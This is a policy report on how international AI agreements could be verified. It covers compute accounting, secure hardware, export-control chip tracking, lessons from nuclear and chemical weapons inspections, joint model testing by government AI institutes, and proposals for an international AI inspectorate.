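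One use of this equipment is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows how all its chips were used over time. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40% utilisation takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 8% of that capacity. To show that no such run had taken place, the operator would therefore have to account for more than 92% of the year's capacity, including idle time.

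Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler method that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Such a group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it would be inefficient as part of a large training run. An inspector would need to see the equipment and monitor it, but would not have to read any code. This method might be among the easiest for a state to accept.

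In November 2024, they also thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor, which sits next to an AI chip and monitors it, in less than two years. The MIRI summary of March 2026 still says that current chip security does not protect against a well-resourced attacker and that better tamper-proofing has yet to be developed. The two-year estimate was evidently for the engineering, and nobody seems to have begun that work.

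### Checking a run without seeing the model

Neither the United States nor China would hand over its best model's weights to let the other check whether it had kept a promise. Weapons inspections involve the same conflict between openness and security. For AI, the conflict may have a partial solution, because a computer can check a calculation and report only whether it was correct.

Harack and colleagues propose installing simple verification hardware in each country's data centres and building one more data centre that both sides have examined and trust. This mutually verified centre would run privacy-preserving computations, which give an answer without exposing the data behind it. Together with the partial re-running of work that Scher and Thiergart describe, a check could go roughly like this:

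1. A device beside the chips records digital fingerprints of their work. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the underlying file changes but does not reveal what is in it.
2. The operator declares what the chips were doing.
3. The verifier picks some stretches of the run at random, and the operator sends the data and code for those stretches to the mutually verified centre.
4. The centre repeats the calculations and compares the results with the fingerprints.
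5. The verifier learns whether they match. The data, code and weights never reach the verifier.

If a run has 10,000 stretches, repeating 300 of them means redoing 3% of the work. If 1% of the declarations were false, the verifier would catch at least one about 95% of the time, as with the chips. The trusted centre can therefore be far smaller than the ones it checks. It must tolerate small differences, because AI calculations do not always give exactly the same result when repeated. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to limit this variation.

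Building a data centre that both governments trust is harder than doing the verification calculations. Each government has to believe that the centre will not leak its secrets and that the other side cannot make it give a false answer. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". National control helps little, because a centre controlled by one government would be useless to the other.

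Governments could protect a model during testing by running it in a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and neither side can see the other's data inside it. Nvidia's chips already have a version, called Confidential Computing. A tester could use such an environment to confirm that the model being tested is the same one the developer trained or offers to customers. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a hostile state.

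The idea has supporters in both countries, though neither of the two cited here speaks for a government. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University, makes much the same case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also wants systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, so that the developer is not the only one holding them.

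Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and treat the three as complementary. Inspections and interviews are oversight, cryptographic evidence is proof, and monitoring devices or a shared data centre are infrastructure. The division is useful because the approaches require different kinds of trust. Inspections require trust in the inspectors, cryptographic proofs in the mathematics and the device that runs them, and a shared data centre in everybody who built it.

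Shih and colleagues also want research on these tools that both countries can trust. Chinese officials would see a monitoring device designed by American engineers alone as a possible spying device, however good it was. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical skills together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

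All of this applies to data centres. Harack and colleagues are much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where political obstacles are severe.

### Export controls build records

The United States runs the largest effort to track AI chips. It does this to keep them from China, not to verify safety promises, but the records could still help a verifier. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that when the US government agreed in May 2025 to large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, it attached security and reporting requirements for selected users. Scher and Thiergart add that controls that concentrate compute in fewer countries reduce the number of governments that must cooperate for a verification scheme to work.

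In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls to rented computing power. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips. The rule also covers data centres elsewhere that provide large amounts of computing power to customers in restricted countries. The article cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

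UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which was based on a report published before the rule came out, says exporters and data centre operators will have to find out who owns and controls their customers. The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule collects information about sites far too small to matter for a treaty on the largest runs. Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that the rule opens an important route to scrutiny but will "come down to enforcement".

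Congress may soon add location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the act in the annual defence bill. The final bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

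In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. At the end of November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. That makes it hard to argue that all tracking is infeasible, although running software on a cooperative customer's machines is easier than producing proof that would satisfy a rival state.

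The bill is looser than a verifier would want. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. That text gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and listed "periodic" inspections among the options. Periodic inspections need not be random, and the 95% figure above holds only for random checks, though the department could still choose to make them random.

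### Export controls also damage trust

CSET considers it indisputable that smugglers are diverting AI chips to countries including China, though nobody knows how many. Smuggled chips would be missing from a verifier's register, and their owners have a reason not to declare them later, because doing so might expose the supplier and invite punishment. If the United States and China agreed to exchange lists of their chips, they would probably need an amnesty for illegally acquired chips, because the lists would otherwise be incomplete from the start.

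Buyers can also turn to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the new bills with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He thinks chip controls are having the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He is arguing against the bills, and Huawei's growth has other causes, including Beijing's wish to stop depending on American chips. But if he is even partly right, the controls seriously weaken verification. The United States can count chips because its companies and allies make nearly all of them, and as China makes more of its own, American records will cover less of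 the world's compute.

The damage to trust is clearest with Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for China to comply with American rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to get into it. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no evidence of either.

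China's worry was reasonable, although the country also had commercial reasons to cast doubt on an American product while its own chip makers were growing. An American law would require the feature, an American company would install it and American officials would use the results. A Chinese buyer could not easily confirm that a chip reporting its location did nothing else. To guard against this kind of danger, Baker and colleagues recommend open designs that experts on all sides can examine, and suggest that no single party should be able to use a verification tool to enforce a rule.

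They also think better verification could reduce the need for bans. If the United States could confirm what a foreign customer did with its chips, it could permit harmless uses and still stop military ones, which would give the customer a reason to accept monitoring. Under a flat ban, the customer has no such incentive, and a buyer who expects to be cut off has good reason to keep American monitoring out of its data centres. So far, export controls have done more to help the United States monitor other countries than to help countries monitor each other.

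### The size of a run and the safety of a model

An article in War on the Rocks describes a possible agreement under which the United States and China would announce any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. This would reduce surprise and could be worth having, but each side could still build what it liked, and neither would have to make its models safe. The article argues that such an agreement is plausible only while neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent, since a country far enough ahead would gain nothing by giving warning.

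A compute record shows how large a training run was. Two developers who used the same number of chips for the same number of days would have identical compute records, even if one removed instructions for making biological weapons from its training data and the other left them in. Low compute use does not guarantee safety either, because algorithms keep improving, as De Mooy noted.

Baker and colleagues say that confirming a run stayed under a limit on operations does not settle whether the limit addresses the danger. That question needs a separate analysis. *Position* (2026), a paper about what behavioural tests of a model can establish, observes that layered schemes for verifying AI agreements mainly govern the infrastructure around a model. It calls for evidence about the model's internal workings to complement these schemes.

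Compute checks can still make a safety test more trustworthy, because they help establish which model a developer trained and whether the testers have that same model. The testers then have to find out whether it is dangerous, and in 2026 MIRI thought models were improving faster than anyone's ability to test them.

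## What do weapons inspections show about states that control what is inspected?

Proposals for checking data centres borrow much of their method from weapons inspections, including registers, random checks and tamper-proof equipment. Weapons inspectors have decades of experience with the main difficulty in those proposals, which is that the state being checked usually owns or licenses everything inspectors need to see. One weapons inspection system could not work without state control, but in other cases states used that control to deceive inspectors.

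### The state keeps the books and inspectors check them

Most countries have promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), the IAEA's model for these inspection agreements, obliges each state to run its own system to account for and control nuclear material. The agency then checks that system's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. According to an IAEA article, the idea was that international checks would build on the work of a national organisation in each country.

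The parts fit together roughly as follows.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and describes the facilities that hold it.
2. It divides the facilities into areas, and operators record everything that enters, leaves or stays in each one.
3. Staff regularly count and measure what is there, and inspectors repeat some of the measurements on a random sample.
4. Inspectors seal containers and install cameras. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they can usually skip measuring the contents again.
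5. For each area, the IAEA works out how much material is missing from the books and how accurate that figure is.

The sum in the last step is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the count finds 517 kg, inspectors have to judge whether somebody took the other 3 kg or the measurements were slightly off.

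This judgement is much harder in a large plant. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, roughly enough for ten bombs. The model agreement therefore backs up the accounts with seals and cameras, which can show that somebody moved material even when the measurements cannot.

State control helps nuclear inspectors a great deal because the government can make every operator keep the same kind of records. In 2024 the IAEA (2025) carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. With so few visits, it could hardly have compiled those records itself.

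In return, the state keeps considerable power over the inspectors. It can reject individual inspectors, although the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries, can step in if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. The state can also insist that inspectors study sensitive designs on its premises. The agency must keep what it learns confidential and can publish even a summary only if the Board and the states concerned agree. UK AISI is therefore freer to publish what it finds in an American AI model than the IAEA is to publish what it finds in a Belgian reactor. But the governments on the Board see the important findings and can act on them.

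The rule for when to act may be the part of nuclear inspections most useful for AI. The IAEA's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that it has diverted material, as long as the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. A state therefore gains little by refusing inspectors access. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

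The model agreement also has a military exemption, which is narrower than the one in the EU's AI Act. A state may take nuclear material out of the inspection system for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, and need not reveal military secrets. But it must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition. A similar rule for AI would let a defence ministry use chips in secret as long as it declared how many it had taken.

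### Iraq hid its work outside the declared sites

Until the 1990s, the IAEA mainly checked what states had declared. Iraq had a full inspection agreement and ran a secret nuclear weapons programme anyway. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Checking the accounts for declared material gave little warning because the programme mostly used material Iraq had not declared. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

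The inspectors failed mostly because of limits on where they could go and what they could ask. Their failure and later events in North Korea persuaded the IAEA that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities, and needed more legal authority to do so. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must provide information about related work, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material.

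Each state decides whether to accept the protocol. In 2024, 182 states had full inspection agreements and 137 of them also had the protocol, according to the IAEA. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182. It cannot give the same assurance about what the other 107 may not have declared, though it does not suspect them of building bombs. It took a war to expose the old nuclear system's weakness in Iraq, and a treaty based on national chip registers would start with the same weakness.

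Inspectors can miss much of a weapons programme even when they have wide access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, while UN inspectors with unusually broad powers were in the country. The inspectors learned the truth after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fell out with the family and defected.

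### The Soviet programme that nobody could inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its germ weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work on medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but the treaty gave them no right to visit the plant.

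Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to a lack of verification and too much reliance on what states reported about themselves. Soviet state control made this worse. The government owned the laboratories, employed the scientists and censored the press, so almost the only people who could safely tell the truth were those who had left the country.

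The discovery did not lead to inspections. According to a history of the Soviet programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States opposed stronger monitoring from 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defending against germ weapons. This meant giving up a chance to inspect the Russian laboratories it still worried about. Later talks also broke down over companies' trade secrets and export controls, according to War on the Rocks.

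### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member that suspects another of cheating to request a challenge inspection. The germ weapons treaty has no such provision. According to Wasil and colleagues, a challenge inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state cannot refuse it. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

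This failure came from the governments that could have used the power. A government that requests an inspection must publicly accuse another state, perhaps reveal how it got its evidence, and face embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. It may also expect the accused state to demand an inspection in return. When Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention, other members relied on fact-finding missions and eventually suspended some of its rights.

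The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though this is almost impossible to measure. An AI agreement could rely less on accusations by choosing many inspections at random, since a random visit does not imply that anyone suspects the host.

### How open can a state afford to be?

Governments often resist inspections even when they have nothing illegal to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and another that wants to check whether it has. Openness helps the second state catch cheating, but it also reveals information that would help it attack. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes too vulnerable to attack.

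A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Measure openness from 0 to 1, and let it equal the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. The inspected state would gain 20 from arming in secret but lose 30 if caught, so cheating does not pay when

(1 − openness) × 20 < openness × 30, which means openness > 0.4

The inspecting state gains 25 from keeping the deal. An attack would be worth 50 × openness to it, because more openness gives it better information about targets. It will therefore keep the deal when

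50 × openness < 25, which means openness < 0.5

Any level of openness between 0.4 and 0.5 can support a deal. If inspections revealed twice as much about the host's defences, the upper limit would fall to 0.25, below the minimum of 0.4, and no deal would be possible.

Coe and Vaynman draw two conclusions that go against common assumptions. If inspections revealed nothing useful for an attack, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. And if satellites or spies can already see enough from outside, a deal needs no inspections. Coe and Vaynman test their argument on several negotiations.

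| Negotiation | Could rivals see enough from outside? | What inspections might have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, because ships took years to build in open yards | Little, since nobody needed inspections | Treaties that held for over a decade |
| Armies and air forces, same period | No, because civilian factories and conscripts could switch to war quickly | Britain's dangerously low stocks of war material | No agreement |
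| Missiles in fixed silos (SALT I, 1972) | Yes, with satellites | Little, since nobody needed inspections | Agreement |
| Mobile intermediate-range missiles (INF Treaty, 1987) | No | Secrets of permitted missiles | Agreement, once negotiators had narrowed the inspections |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 1991 to 2003 | No | Saddam Hussein's personal security | No deal, then war |

The missile treaty of 1987 is the most encouraging case. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators settled on much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

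Iraq is the most discouraging case. It had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the office that concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam Hussein. Saddam feared, with good reason, that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which was part of the reason the United States went to war in 2003.

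A weakness of the theory is that the danger of an inspection is hard to measure before the talks succeed or fail, so someone could too easily conclude from a failure that the danger was severe. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by relying on what officials said at the time, including in British cabinet papers and Saddam's taped meetings.

Their argument also suggests that the kind of state control matters. Inspections are safest for a country with a free press where civilian companies own the relevant sites, because an inspector has fewer military secrets nearby to discover by accident. They are most dangerous for a closed state whose army runs the sites. A government that moved its AI development into a defence ministry would therefore make that work harder for foreigners to inspect, even if it sincerely wanted an agreement.

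In Iran, this affected what inspectors could see. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, they closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this, arguing that access to the bases could have given the United States targets. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that the IAEA had been inspecting. By that November, inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, but the IAEA (2025) had not regained full access. The attackers already knew where the main plants were, so inspections may not have helped them. Still, other governments will have noticed that admitting inspectors did not prevent an attack.

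States can also end inspections over an unrelated dispute. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022 and suspended the New START treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other as well as before.

### Three inspections or seven?

In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how much openness was enough. Instruments could detect tests in the air or under water from far away, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union. By 1960 the Soviets were offering three inspections a year while the Americans suggested 20, according to TIME. The Soviets withdrew their offer in 1961,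 complaining of "NATO spies".

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two sides closer. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But he thought he was accepting an American offer of two to four inspections. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the confusion to informal conversations between the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, held without an interpreter. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

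Seven inspections would have given a better chance of catching a secret test than three. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year that instruments could not identify, and thought other American information might eliminate as many as half. If 25 remained and four of them were secret tests, seven visits to randomly chosen sites would have had a 76% chance of catching at least one, compared with 42% for three, assuming inspectors always recognised a test. With a single secret test, the chances would have been 28% and 12%. Inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites first, but they could also have missed a test, because evidence of a small explosion deep underground can be hard to find.

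So seven inspections were better than three, but neither number could guarantee catching a cheat. War on the Rocks observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. At the time, The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported that advances in seismology made the American demand look unnecessary. Scientists from both countries had also suggested sealed automatic recording stations, known as "black boxes". Kennedy replied that two or three would not be nearly enough.

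Khrushchev called anything above three inspections a year tantamount to spying. An American government paper from 1963 acknowledged that access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets. On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of even three inspections, according to a telegram from the American negotiator Averell Harriman quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspections.

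Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the terms of this treaty well, but the disagreement over inspections may not have been the only obstacle to a complete ban. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev mainly wanted a treaty to isolate China, and the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were soon preparing larger underground tests. Some officials in Washington would probably have opposed a complete ban even if Moscow had accepted seven inspections.

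### Better analysis can make an agreement harder

War on the Rocks applies this history to AI and argues that solving one part of the verification problem can make another part worse. Software that helps a monitor spot a forbidden training run can also reveal secrets in the same data. It might show, from a series of harmless-looking reports, how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are or how quickly the country could redirect them to military work. A government would also have to worry about what a rival could learn by analysing the stored reports with a better model ten years later.

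In the invented example, suppose new software lets inspectors catch twice as much cheating from the same access. The openness a deal requires then falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the software also reveals twice as much about the host's defences, the upper limit on openness falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a deal is still possible. If it reveals three times as much, the limit falls to about 0.17, below the required 0.2, and no deal is possible even though inspectors can catch more cheating.

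The article shows that this could happen in AI but gives no example of it happening yet. Better analysis of satellite images might also have the opposite effect, by letting a state check more from outside and ask for less access. The article's proposed remedy is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state confirm what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The missile factory sensor did part of this in the 1980s. Several of the technical schemes for data centres have the same aim, but according to the article, nobody knows whether they would withstand a hostile state.

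### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium removed from a building is missing from the inventory. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The usual alternative is to count chips, which works fairly well for training but less well for a finished model, because it can run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

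Germ weapons are a closer match in this respect, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. A War on the Rocks article, drawing on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), compares them with missiles. A missile silo is large, fixed and distinctive, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The article places AI between the two, because a big data centre is easy to see but the same chips can serve a chatbot or an army. If AI is closer to germ weapons despite its visible data centres, the record is discouraging, because the germ weapons treaty still has no inspectors.

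Governments ran most early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies own most frontier AI and have trade secrets to protect. This makes inspection harder, but inspectors already visit private factories under the chemical weapons treaty, and a national authority in each country deals with the companies. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, private ownership may even help if the companies keep military work away from the sites that inspectors visit.

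The lack of an agreed measure of safety is harder to get around. The IAEA can say how many kilograms of nuclear material are missing, but there is no unit for how safe a model is. Arms treaties often avoided a similar problem by limiting something easier to count. The naval treaties capped the tonnage and gun size of warships, so nobody had to agree on how dangerous a navy was. Baker and colleagues give an example of a similar rule for AI, which would require developers to test, before deploying a model widely, whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. An inspector could confirm that a developer had run the test, but the test might be a poor one.

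AI also changes much faster than the weapons that older treaties covered. A battleship took years to build, so rivals had time to notice and respond, whereas a developer can alter a model's behaviour in days with further training. Treaties can allow for some change. Under the IAEA's model agreement, inspectors must take account of new technology, and there is a simplified way to amend the detailed procedures. But governments are often slow to use such provisions. The members of the chemical weapons treaty first added to its list of banned chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. More than a year earlier, attackers had used a nerve agent missing from the list in the English city of Salisbury.

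## Would an international body verify better than national ones?

An AI treaty would need somebody to revise its rules as the technology changed and to check that members obeyed them. National institutes could share this work, or governments could create an international inspectorate. Governments could also have national regulators oversee the companies and an international body check the regulators. So far only the cooperation between institutes exists, and it isn't based on a treaty.

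### Ten institutes that test together

NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). The members agreed on the name in San Diego in December 2025, replacing one that contained the word "safety". According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the network's mandate also shifted towards measurement methods. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* identifies Britain as the network's coordinator.

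Members had run three joint tests by July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes one that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest test covered AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains how the institutes divided the work.

Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour, and people then checked those judgements. Britain led a part on cyber attacks. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models on public hacking benchmarks, changing one setting at a time to see its effect.

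The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. Their best results in any language were about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier test of ordinary conversation. The earlier test used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough.

The results about testing itself are probably more useful. The judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. Suppose people consider 400 of 1,000 runs safe, and a judge model passes those 400 plus 230 that people failed. It will report a pass rate of 63% instead of 40%. An institute that used only the judge to save money would badly overstate how safe the agent was.

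The cyber tests had a different fault. Agents ran into software bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model fails 60 tasks out of 100 and meets bugs on 40% of those, the bugs affected 24 tasks. The institutes noted that agents could have found a way around the bugs, so the model's true score could be anywhere from 40 to 64, though an institute working alone might have published only the score of 40.

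But the network anonymised every model, so customers and regulators cannot use the results to judge a particular product. Anonymity is defensible in a study of methods and may have made the tests easier to agree on. The United States is also not listed as a participant in the language or agent tests, although it belongs to the network and has most of the leading developers.

The network has no power to make a company supply a model or a member share one. Each institute brings only the access it already has at home, so membership did not help UK AISI when Anthropic left it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. The EU's AI Office can demand a model under European law, but confidentiality rules might stop it from sharing the results with Japan or Kenya.

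### An inspectorate that nobody has to call in

An international inspectorate would get its access from a treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes what such a body might look like. It does not address whether the United States and China would ever agree to it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues began with a database of 99 checking mechanisms from 33 arms treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times as often as two-country treaties did. They think this is because hundreds of countries cannot easily organise inspections of one another, and because governments find a neutral body's findings harder to dismiss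 as political.

The database records what negotiators chose, but not which inspectors caught cheats. The percentages also seem to correspond to 18 of 38 mechanisms and 3 of 61, and many of those mechanisms come from the same treaties, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be. The pattern still makes it likely that a large AI treaty would have its own inspectors.

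Another pattern shaped the design more. Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other, because they could afford permanent cameras and sensors. The proposed AI body would therefore watch continuously and visit only when it had a reason. It would have three parts:

1. A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any data that companies volunteered from their own systems.
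2. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a member's request, and would visit the most important sites routinely.
3. Some anomalies in computing would trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to ask for it.

Automatic triggers are meant to solve the problem that left the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections unused. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, governments have not requested these inspections when the suspected country had a powerful protector. With automatic triggers, governments would agree in advance on what prompts an inspection. For example, if a data centre declared 20,000 chips but drew enough electricity for 60,000, inspectors would come even if the host country had a powerful protector.

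A trigger would also make it easier for a government to accept a visit without looking guilty, because most of the sites it flagged would be innocent. If five of 1,000 data centres were breaking the rules, a trigger that flagged 80% of the cheats and 2% of the honest sites would flag four cheats and about 20 honest sites, so only one visit in six would find a violation. The drawback is that inspectors might learn something valuable in each of the 20 or so innocent data centres they entered.

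Politics could still influence when inspections happen, because governments would set the threshold that triggers them. A country with something to hide would argue for a trigger so insensitive that it rarely went off, and could cite the burden on honest sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the question of how to set the threshold for later work. Much of the data would also come from the governments under suspicion, which run or regulate the electricity grids and keep the export records. The treaty would still need a penalty for refusing a required visit, since the trigger can't make a country admit inspectors.

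The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which inspired the monitoring network, has a system of 337 monitoring facilities that has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. But its treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, so the organisation cannot carry out the on-site inspections the treaty describes. Without full political support, an international AI body could likewise have good data on electricity use but no right to enter a building.

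Inspectors would also need something definite to look for, because AI chips have many civilian uses, unlike a nerve agent such as sarin. Inspectors could check how a developer works instead of judging how dangerous its model is. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

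### Checking the regulator instead of the company

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that met them, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Each country's own regulator would deal with its developers, and the international body would rarely enter a company.

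Aviation and finance already have arrangements like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits countries' ability to oversee air safety. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examines countries' rules against money laundering and assesses 11 practical outcomes to see whether the rules work. It puts countries with weak systems on a "grey" or "black" list, which can make foreign banks wary of dealing with them.

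For AI, Trager and colleagues suggest that a certified country would license the training or deployment of models above about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The compute and chip thresholds are reasonably consistent, since 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to do 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the speeds used earlier for larger runs. The proposal dates from 2023, when far fewer models were that large, and it allows for raising or lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve.

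Member countries would enforce the certificates through trade. They would ban imports of goods made with any AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to such countries. Customs officers and courts in each member country would impose the penalties, so the international body would not have to punish anyone.

Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from exports that use its own AI, and proper regulation would cost it $1.5 billion a year. If members of the scheme buy 10% of those exports, staying out costs the country $1 billion in lost sales, and it will probably stay out. If they buy 20%, staying out costs $2 billion and it pays to join. Each new member therefore makes membership more attractive to the rest. This is why Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think the scheme could start with just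 a few major countries.

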